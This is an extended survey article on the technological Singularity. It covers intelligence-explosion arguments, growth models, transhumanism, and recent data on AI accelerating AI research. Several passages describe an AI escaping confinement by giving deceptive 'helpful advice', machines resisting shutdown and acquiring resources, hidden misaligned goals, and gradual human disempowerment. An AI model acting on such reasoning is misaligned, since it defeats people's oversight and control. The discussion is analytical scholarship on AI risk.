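# Must technological change end human life as we know it? The Singularity, transhumanism and the choice between extinction, transcendence and stasis

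## What the Singularity is and what the three-way choice claims

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea, which philosophers, computer scientists and scholars of religion have argued over since. Most people who take it seriously expect it to come through superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field.

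Some of them argue that once machines can outthink people, humans will either die out or lose the world to the machines, unless they turn themselves into something that can live alongside them. The only other way out, on this view, is for technical progress to stop for good before then. These outcomes are called extinction, transcendence and stasis, and the claim that they are the only three is called the trilemma. This trilemma is reconstructed from several authors. None of them puts it in quite this form, and some would reject parts of it.

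### From an obituary to a forecast

Accounts of the word usually start with a sentence in *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memorial article about his friend. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early computers, had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

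In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance because a denominator reaches zero. In the most extreme kind, called an essential singularity, the function approaches no value near that point, not even infinity. Ulam did not explain the metaphor or mention thinking machines, and his wording does not make clear which of the two men chose the term.

The idea that machines would surpass people has a separate origin. In 1951 Alan Turing concluded that once machine thinking had started it would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this passage near the start of a timeline of such ideas. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities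 of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. The better machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, still treats Good's passage as the basic argument.

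*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good added that it would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Six years earlier, in a lecture at IBM, he had said that the intelligence explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000, but none was.

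Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He also thought Good had recognized the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not worked out its consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

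In his abstract, Vinge predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end "shortly after". His friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates in the body of the paper. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a wider range that has not yet ended.

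He listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arrive:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

All but the biological route depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of that hardware, which is weak evidence for a forecast about minds. He partly conceded this, since he expected the software to take many false starts and self-aware machines to appear only once hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

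### Three claims under one name

Later writers have used "Singularity" for several claims that are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of superintelligent machines, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). A reference entry on the Alignment Forum pairs each school with its best-known figure.

Accelerating change is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's school of thought. It holds that new technology helps people make newer technology, so the pace of change keeps rising, while people intuitively expect about as much change ahead as they have already lived through. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can extend them into the future. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* takes a similar definition from Kurzweil's 2005 book: a future period of change so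 rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed".

A second school, the event horizon, goes back to Vinge. It holds that people cannot foresee what minds much better than their own will do, so prediction fails once such minds take over. Vinge said science-fiction writers were the first to feel this. They had once set their unimaginable futures millions of years ahead, but now they met "an opaque wall across the future" within decades.

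Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones. According to Chalmers, people now often use "the singularity" to mean this loop.

The strong forms of these claims conflict. If forecasters can predict the 2040s by extending smooth curves, the future is not yet unpredictable. An intelligence explosion doesn't require a long history of acceleration, and could begin in a decade of slow progress if somebody found the right design. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) rightly lists the emergence of superintelligence separately from the intelligence explosion, since people might slowly build a superintelligent machine without any loop of self-improvement. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed equations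 of economic growth.

The trilemma requires superintelligence, however it arrives. The intelligence explosion matters mainly because it would leave so little time to react. Acceleration alone is not enough, because a world could change faster every year and still have ordinary people in charge. The event horizon undermines the argument. If nothing beyond it is predictable, no one can claim that exactly three outcomes are possible there. Vinge accepts both the horizon and the explosion, and is inconsistent as a result: he declares that existing models "must be discarded" but then reasons about what lies beyond the horizon by analogy with how humans treat animals.

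### Transhuman, posthuman, godlike

Transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, offers the hope that they might go through such a change and not merely suffer it. The British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley did most to popularise the name, in his short essay *Transhumanism* (1957). Huxley wrote that human beings find themselves managing directors of the business of evolution, a job they were not asked to take and cannot refuse. He thought the job was to realise human possibilities as fully as they can, since most people live far below their capacity.

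Compared with Vinge, Huxley wrote little about machines in the essay. He wanted better education, towns that were not ugly, techniques for spiritual experience, and a population policy that aimed at "quality of people, not mere quantity". His formula for the new belief was "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet in the next paragraph he promises a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a form of the extinct species *Homo erectus*. These two claims are in tension, because a creature that different from us has not obviously remained man. Every later version of transcendence has the same difficulty.

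Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traced Huxley's use of the word "transhumanism" to a private note of February 1951, which proposed it as a name for "the religion of the future". Huxley then used it in public lectures in Washington that April. Many writers wrongly credit him with coining it in 1927 or 1957. The French engineer Jean Coutrot had already written of *transhumanisme* in 1937, though he meant a union of different humanisms rather than evolutionary change, and the Canadian author W. D. Lighthall used the word in 1940. Dunér dates the present-day movement to the 1970s and says its members seldom discuss Huxley at length. They emphasize science and technology, including gene editing and the abolition of death, and hold that humanity has no fixed essence and may steer its own evolution.

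That steering might end in the posthuman, a being or condition so far beyond present human capacities that "human" no longer fits it. Vinge, whose subtitle is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, used the word for the period after greater-than-human minds have taken the lead. The difference matters for the trilemma because a post-human era might contain no former humans.

Apotheosis means raising a mortal to divine rank, as the Romans did with dead emperors. Here it refers to the hope that humans or their successors will gain godlike powers. Vinge imagined a world of obedient superhuman servants, which he called a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. He closed with the physicist Freeman Dyson's description of God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". People disagree about whether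 this language is figurative or expresses a religious hope in technical terms. A later section compares the Singularity with religious promises of salvation.

### The three outcomes in Vinge's paper

Vinge's 1993 paper already includes all three options, though he did not set them side by side or call them a choice.

Vinge predicted the end of the human era in his paper's abstract, and in the body he included outcomes other than death. Physical extinction is "one possibility", he wrote, and perhaps not the scariest. A world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for systems of about human ability, inside devices or as components of larger minds. Some of these might only process signals. Others might be rather like people, but with a single-minded devotion to their task that would put a person of our time in a mental hospital. None would need to be flesh and blood, yet they might be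 the nearest thing left to what we call human.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed keeping such minds under control by confining them, physically or by rules, while people used their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that over years of such thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to let the prisoner escape. This prisoner has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind sped up. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, as a human differs from a dog, and he doubted that a dog thinking at high speed for a thousand years would have one human insight.

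Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that people competing with one another would prefer a machine without them. This argument is about incentives rather than what engineers can do, so it would not apply to a safe machine that was also the most useful one, but Vinge assumed that no such machine would exist.

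Near the end of the paper, Vinge turned to transcendence. If people could tailor the Singularity to their most extravagant hopes, he wrote, they would ask that humans become "their own successors". He had most hope for intelligence amplification, which enlarges human ability through networks, interfaces and brain implants instead of building a separate mind. He thought it was probably easier than pure AI because it starts from a mind that already works. He had also hoped it would be safer, but admitted he was not convinced. Amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and humans have evolved to regard competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be gentler. He was troubled even by the prospect of success, because a mind that lives for thousands of years must grow or else repeat itself like a tape loop, and a mind that has grown enough may have little fellow-feeling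 for the person it once was.

Stasis is the outcome Vinge described for a world in which the Singularity never came. He took seriously the philosophical arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds, and also the chance that brains are much more powerful than they look. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought hardware equal to a brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority thought single neurons might compute so much that the machines of the day fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. In that case, engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, but none would wake up. Vinge thought the result would probably look like "a golden age" and would also be an end of progress. He borrowed the picture from the biologist Gunther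 Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* forecast this outcome and named transhuman intelligence as one development that would upset the forecast.

In Vinge's picture of stasis, progress stalls without anyone deciding to stop it. He was scathing about the idea of a deliberate halt. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government is terrified of it, because advances in automation bring such military, economic and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He therefore describes stasis but denies that anyone could choose it. Writers who do want to choose it need relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop a technology, and they have to answer his argument.

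### De Garis's three camps

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist who spent the 1990s trying to build artificial brains, described a political camp for each outcome. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that the dominant question of this century would be whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly more capable than humans. Cosmists want to build them and accept the risk that the machines will wipe out humanity, because they value godlike minds more than the survival of one species. Terrans consider any such risk unacceptable and want to stop the work, by force if necessary. Cyborgists hope to avoid the conflict by adding artilect components to their own brains until they become artilects themselves.

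De Garis expected the quarrel to end in a war that would kill billions, but this is speculation. His account of people's motives is more useful, because it shows that a person might *want* each of the outcomes, including the one Vinge treated as the catastrophe. It also shows why transcendence is not an easy compromise. A Terran would see a neighbour whose brain is mostly machine as another artilect, and one that is harder to spot.

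### The argument in numbered form

Put together from these authors, the trilemma runs as follows.

1. Someone will build superintelligence unless everyone stops.
2. Humans who remain as they are cannot keep their place beside it.
3. So humans will perish, or machines will replace them, or humans will become like the machines.
4. The only alternative is a permanent halt.

The claim that someone will build superintelligence comes from Vinge's argument from competition. That argument assumes superintelligence is possible, which he argued for but did not regard as settled. The section "Whether humanity could refuse, and what refusing would cost" is about whether competition is as irresistible as he thought, so it also bears on the final step.

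Vinge also holds that unaltered humans must lose their place, whereas Good hoped for a docile machine. Vinge's view depends on an intelligence explosion being fast and strong, and on every method of control failing. "From self-improving machines to the loss of human control" discusses both premises.

The third step does not follow by logic alone, because a species can lose its place without dying out, as many animal species have. Vinge's own best case allows for people who decline to change and whose altered relatives treat them kindly, and might even let them feel like "masters of godlike slaves". Those people have neither died out nor transcended. "Whether the three outcomes cover every possibility" discusses whether such cases break the trilemma or only add a branch to it, along with the longer lists of outcomes that philosophers have drawn up. For the hopeful branch, "Becoming posthuman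 as a way to survive" examines the proposed methods, and "Whether a person or a species survives such a transformation" considers whether anyone who used them would still exist afterwards. "Those who welcome replacement by machines, and their critics" examines the value judgement, unstated in most versions of the argument, that replacement would be a loss.

The halt has to be permanent, because a pause would only delay the building of a superhuman mind. It would also have to be wider than a ban on thinking machines. Only one of Vinge's four routes is a computer that wakes up by itself. The others involve networks, interfaces and biology, and he counted every ordinary improvement in how people find and share information as a small step along the way. If he was right, a society that outlawed artificial minds but kept improving everything else would still reach the Singularity, only more slowly.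 The third option is therefore stasis and not just a world without AI. This is a weak point in the argument, because it assumes there is no safe place to stop between a better search engine and a superhuman mind, which Vinge did not prove.

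## From self-improving machines to the loss of human control

A permanent halt makes sense only if the trilemma's first two premises are right, namely that someone will build superintelligence unless everyone stops, and that humans who stay as they are cannot keep their place beside it. Most people who accept the first premise rely on Good's argument that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design an even better one. That argument doesn't establish how much better the second machine would be, or whether the tenth in the series would be a worthwhile improvement on the ninth.

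### Chalmers's version

Chalmers filled in the steps in 2010. He distinguished human-level AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average person, from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
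2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claimed much less than Vinge did. Every premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were lack of motivation and active prevention. His conclusion is therefore weaker than the trilemma's first premise, that nobody can hold back while others compete.

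When Chalmers gave the argument as a talk, the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but it relies partly on the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person, which is not a precise measure.

Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how the first human-level AI is made. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but improving the process does not produce more intelligent babies, and a more faithful simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent either. Engineers can usually improve programs and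 learning algorithms, however, and Chalmers expected one of these methods to be available.

The third premise, the hardest one, rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. He noted that it could fail if a 10% gain in intelligence led to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then keep improving forever but level off about 21% above where they began. Chalmers thought this unlikely because even the gap in ability between Turing and an average person, which he considered small, made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance".

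For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single, measurable thing, Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence", using two abilities instead. The first, such as programming, has to be able to improve itself, so that better programmers build better programmers. The second is an ability people care about, such as science or warfare, and it has to rise with the first. If both conditions hold, the second ability explodes along with the first.

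Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the design. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, even if the machines never become more intelligent. The sum is correct, but it includes only design time, and building the factories also takes time.

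### What the dispute is about

A one-line equation makes the disagreement easier to see. Let I be the intelligence of the machines on some scale, and suppose they do all the work of improving themselves. Then

dI/dt = kI^p

Here dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises, k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly present intelligence affects further progress. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p.

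| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | – |

With p = 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant. The proportionality thesis implies this exponential growth if each generation takes equally long. With p = 0.5, the machines keep improving, but their percentage growth rate halves each time their intelligence quadruples. With p = 2, the percentage growth rate doubles whenever intelligence does, and I becomes infinite at year ten. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the equation with p = 2 could describe growth only until the machines reach some limit. The trilemma still arises if that limit is far above human ability.

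The dispute is therefore over p, that is, over whether gains in ability outrun the growing difficulty of further gains. Measuring p is hard because different values give similar results at first. After ten years, p = 0.9 gives 2.59, p = 1 gives 2.72 and p = 1.1 gives 2.87, and nobody could tell these figures apart in real data. Yet with p = 0.9 the percentage growth rate slowly falls, while p = 1.1 leads to infinity after a hundred years.

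*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even a clearly rising growth rate would not show whether an intelligence explosion was under way. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than any exponential. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would still be finite at every future date. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the observer already knows the shape of the whole curve.

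Chalmers conceded that the choice of scale also matters. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time depends less on the choice of scale, because its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date.

### Kurzweil's law and Thorstad's objections

For a long time the best-known evidence for high values of p was Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He applied it to computers in particular, arguing that the computing power a dollar buys rises exponentially or faster. When one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, and growth did not slow as computing moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In a 2001 essay on the law, he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

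This kind of acceleration does not have to lead to a break in history. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who traces an accelerating flow of energy through galaxies, living things and machines. Chaisson expects superintelligence to emerge but sees no reason to rank it above earlier steps in the same process.

Kurzweil's curve also leaves out the resources that progress required. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites economists who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by using far more labour and money. Drug research followed the same pattern. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad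 compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He thinks the remaining problems will get harder no matter who does the research.

Falling productivity is one of his five objections. Another is that a single bottleneck limits how much a whole process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth is unchanged, the whole runs only ten times faster. A third is physical limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide. He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains.

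An objection about the burden of proof underlies all of these. Explosive growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so its defenders must provide extraordinary evidence. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model that fitted world population to a curve reaching infinity in 2026. The curve fitted well for a while, but then birth rates fell.

Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis falls well short of that standard. Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy advances were still available. The example also fails to separate intelligence from the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one.

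His other main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* calculates how fast a system improves by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Bostrom considered a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. If the system also supplies most of the design effort, its power enters the equation twice and p is 2. In that model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom based the assumption on an 18-month doubling in hardware and software. Thorstad replies that better hardware has been yielding smaller gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has probably risen. The eighteenfold drop in chip research productivity supports him.

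Defenders have a good reply to the objection from falling productivity, and it comes from the same economics. A standard model makes the growth of technology, A, depend on research effort R and on what people have already discovered:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as people do the research, R grows slowly and a positive β slows progress. If software does the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers. Replacing R with A turns the right-hand side into A^(1+λ−β), so p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find, like the fish in Thorstad's analogy.

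Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this ratio may be above 1 for software, though the evidence is "not conclusive". The paper also cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

Thorstad's evidence on chess is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think explosive economic growth is "hard to avoid" once AI can replace workers, even under conservative assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that their result depends on assuming that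 knowledge spillovers fully offset diminishing returns to everything else.

On balance, Thorstad makes Bostrom's timetable of months look unfounded. He weakens the trilemma much less, because superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. By his own arithmetic, an intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on the philosophers' criticisms, reaches a similar conclusion, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but self-improvement could still quickly bring changes that matter for safety.

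### AI in AI research, 2026

AI companies now use their own systems to do AI research, which provides some figures to compare with the theory. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the company's work from 2021, when people wrote all the code, to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, and that code output per person has grown eightfold. OpenAI has published a chart of what its median researcher spends on coding agents. According to the programmer Willison (2026), it shows spending near zero in February 2026 and roughly $600 a day by late August.

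Spending is an input to research, and lines of code are a poor measure of its output. Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers is more informative. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is the most careful attempt to put such figures together. In it, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. As before, this requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to raise the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the ways one affects the other. The most important is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn produce better algorithms.

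In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at 1. A tripling of efficiency is worth about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must then add at least 15% to research productivity.

The actual figure seems to be about 9% per index point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of that period, and they take a fourfold gain at the end from a survey of Anthropic's own staff. Growth of 9% a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

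Anthropic's staff probably overestimated their own gain, as Cunningham and colleagues say, so 9% may be generous. A separate survey of technical workers also relied on self-reports and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But the return per point is almost certainly rising, because early language models were no use to researchers. Two of the researchers behind the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence suggests that AI is helping to build AI but that this help does not yet sustain itself, and nobody knows how far away the threshold is.

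Two papers from October 2026 examine what might hold back the loop. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some research tasks still need a human, but their share shrinks as AI improves. The gain in research capacity from better technology is then limited by the weaker of two effects, the growth in effective computing power or the easing of the human bottleneck. This usefully corrects Thorstad, because a bottleneck that keeps shrinking fast enough slows an explosion without preventing it.

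*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) considers companies that move a growing share of their automated researchers to other work, such as safety. With returns to research of about 1.4, they could slow an explosion to exponential growth by diverting 47% of these researchers once capability had grown tenfold and 85% once it had grown a thousandfold. Whether an explosion happens would then depend partly on how companies use their machines, though the paper warns that slower growth does not guarantee that oversight keeps up.

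An acceleration might also be lopsided. AI systems do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues think progress there could take off while messier abilities lag. The acceleration might also be brief, because if AI improves only one part of the training process, the neglected part comes to dominate the cost and the acceleration fades. Chalmers's restatement of the argument required gains in the self-improving ability to produce gains in other abilities. That link now looks as doubtful as the self-improvement loop itself, and the loss of human control depends on it, because a machine that excels only at speeding up software could not take control from people.

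### From more intelligent to in charge

The trilemma's second premise rests mainly on Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits, which has some force. Eden quotes Sandberg's remark that a tiny increment in problem-solving and group coordination is why humans "left the other apes in the dust". But rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want. The comparison shows that a species can lose its place when another is sufficiently more capable, but showing that humans would lose theirs to machines also requires an account of what the machines would be trying to do.

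Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* sets out two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. A paperclip maker and a cancer researcher both do better if nobody switches them off or rewrites their goals, and if they have more computers and raw material. People compete for those resources and can switch the machine off. On this account the danger comes from indifference rather than malice, and Eden reports that nearly all serious writers on the Singularity agree.

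Neither thesis alone shows that humans will lose control. The orthogonality thesis describes which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. The convergence thesis holds for an agent that has large, open-ended aims and expects to win a conflict with its owners. A machine told to finish one translation by noon would gain little by acquiring a power station, and a machine weaker than its owners may get more by cooperating with them than by fighting them.

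Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to close the first gap in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. Engineers instead adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different sets of goals would produce that behaviour. By analogy, evolution shaped human appetites to keep people fed, but people invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to diverge from their training in the same way, and they expect this to show only once a machine is strong enough to act on it, when people will have no second attempt.

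The evolutionary example shows that training can miss its target, but not how badly it would miss in machines, because engineers, unlike evolution, inspect what they build and correct it along the way. Chalmers thought the outcome would depend largely on how the machines were built. Those based on human brains would probably inherit human values, including their faults. Others might pass on the values engineers gave the first machines, since a system that values scientific progress has reason to build successors that value it too. He was less hopeful about relying on machines that only answer questions and have no goals of their own, because someone would eventually build machines with goals.

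The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who have studied how humanity might survive powerful AI, doubt that it will do so by giving machines human values. They expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with human ones.

If each generation of machines takes years, engineers can find a bad goal in one and correct it in the next. But if generations follow one another in weeks, and machines do the checking, an error in an early system could pass into all the later ones. Anthropic makes a related point about its own products, that the methods for monitoring AI and shaping its behaviour matter much more once it can fully build its successors. The argument about misaligned goals does not strictly depend on an intelligence explosion, but it is much less urgent without one.

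### Losing control without an explosion

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route that assumes neither a sudden leap nor a machine that plots against anyone. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through votes, laws and purchases, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who are also customers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

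If AI takes over that work, that dependence ends. A government that draws its revenue from automated industry has less reason to keep its citizens healthy or content, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Each loss also makes the others harder to resist, since companies with few human workers can use their wealth to influence the politics and culture that people would otherwise use to restrain them. This can happen even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Firms and countries give up control because those that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not.

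This version of the second premise avoids most of Thorstad's objections, because it works at any value of p as long as machines eventually do most jobs better and more cheaply than people. It also claims less, since people might lose their influence and still live comfortably. Kulveit and colleagues have to show that a population with no economic leverage would sooner or later lose its legal power as well. Pensioners and children have little economic leverage and do not fare badly in most democracies. Their example gives only limited comfort, because they live among working adults who share their interests, and a society in which nobody's work is needed has no precedent.

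### Two senses of "intelligence"

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the argument from misaligned goals fails for a simpler reason. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they argue that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end, because a system could have any amount of it and still aim to make paperclips. But the claim that machines will outstrip people and escape their control requires general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability might well notice that making paperclips is not worth the loss of a planet. If Müller and Cannon are right, no single sense of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

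The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021, when their paper was already in circulation, that instrumental intelligence is enough for both. A system that can find the means to almost any end can also do science, plan a campaign and persuade people, and people could lose control to it whether or not it ever reflected on its purpose. This reply is hard to dismiss because Müller himself has used the instrumental sense. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) counts as intelligent any complex behaviour "that is conducive to reaching goals". Chalmers's argument also avoids the charge in this form, because he stipulated that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, regardless of what happens inside the system.

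Häggström also denied that reflection would make a machine safe. An agent that considers changing its goal has to judge the change by the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would therefore judge a future in which it no longer wanted them to be a poor one. Müller and Cannon can answer that people sometimes come to reject what they most wanted, so reflection must be able to overturn even an agent's main goal. But people have many conflicting desires and can judge one by another. Whether a machine could do the same depends on how engineers build it, and the orthogonality thesis allows for both kinds of machine.

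The objection is more damaging if instrumental ability is not a single capacity. A system could be far better than any person at tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to run a company or hold territory. The step from "more intelligent" to "in charge" would then fail for a practical reason, which better tests of AI systems could reveal. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe would arrive more slowly, but their argument would still hold, since it requires only machines that can take over people's jobs one after another.

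## Becoming posthuman as a way to survive

If people cannot control machines far more capable than themselves, they could try to become as capable as the machines. Transcendence is the outcome in which humans survive this way, by becoming posthuman. Its supporters have to show that people could change fast enough to keep up with the machines, and that posthuman life would be worth living.

### The argument for merging

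Vinge only hoped that humans might become their own successors, but Kurzweil predicts it and gives dates. According to Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures*, he expects computers to pass for human in conversation by 2029, tiny robots to circulate in the human bloodstream by the late 2030s, and the Singularity to arrive by 2045. The article claims that machines replace humanity in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and that he switched to a complete merger of humans and machines in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. This exaggerates the change, because the 2005 book already describes "our human-machine civilization" in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *Humanism and Transhumanism*.

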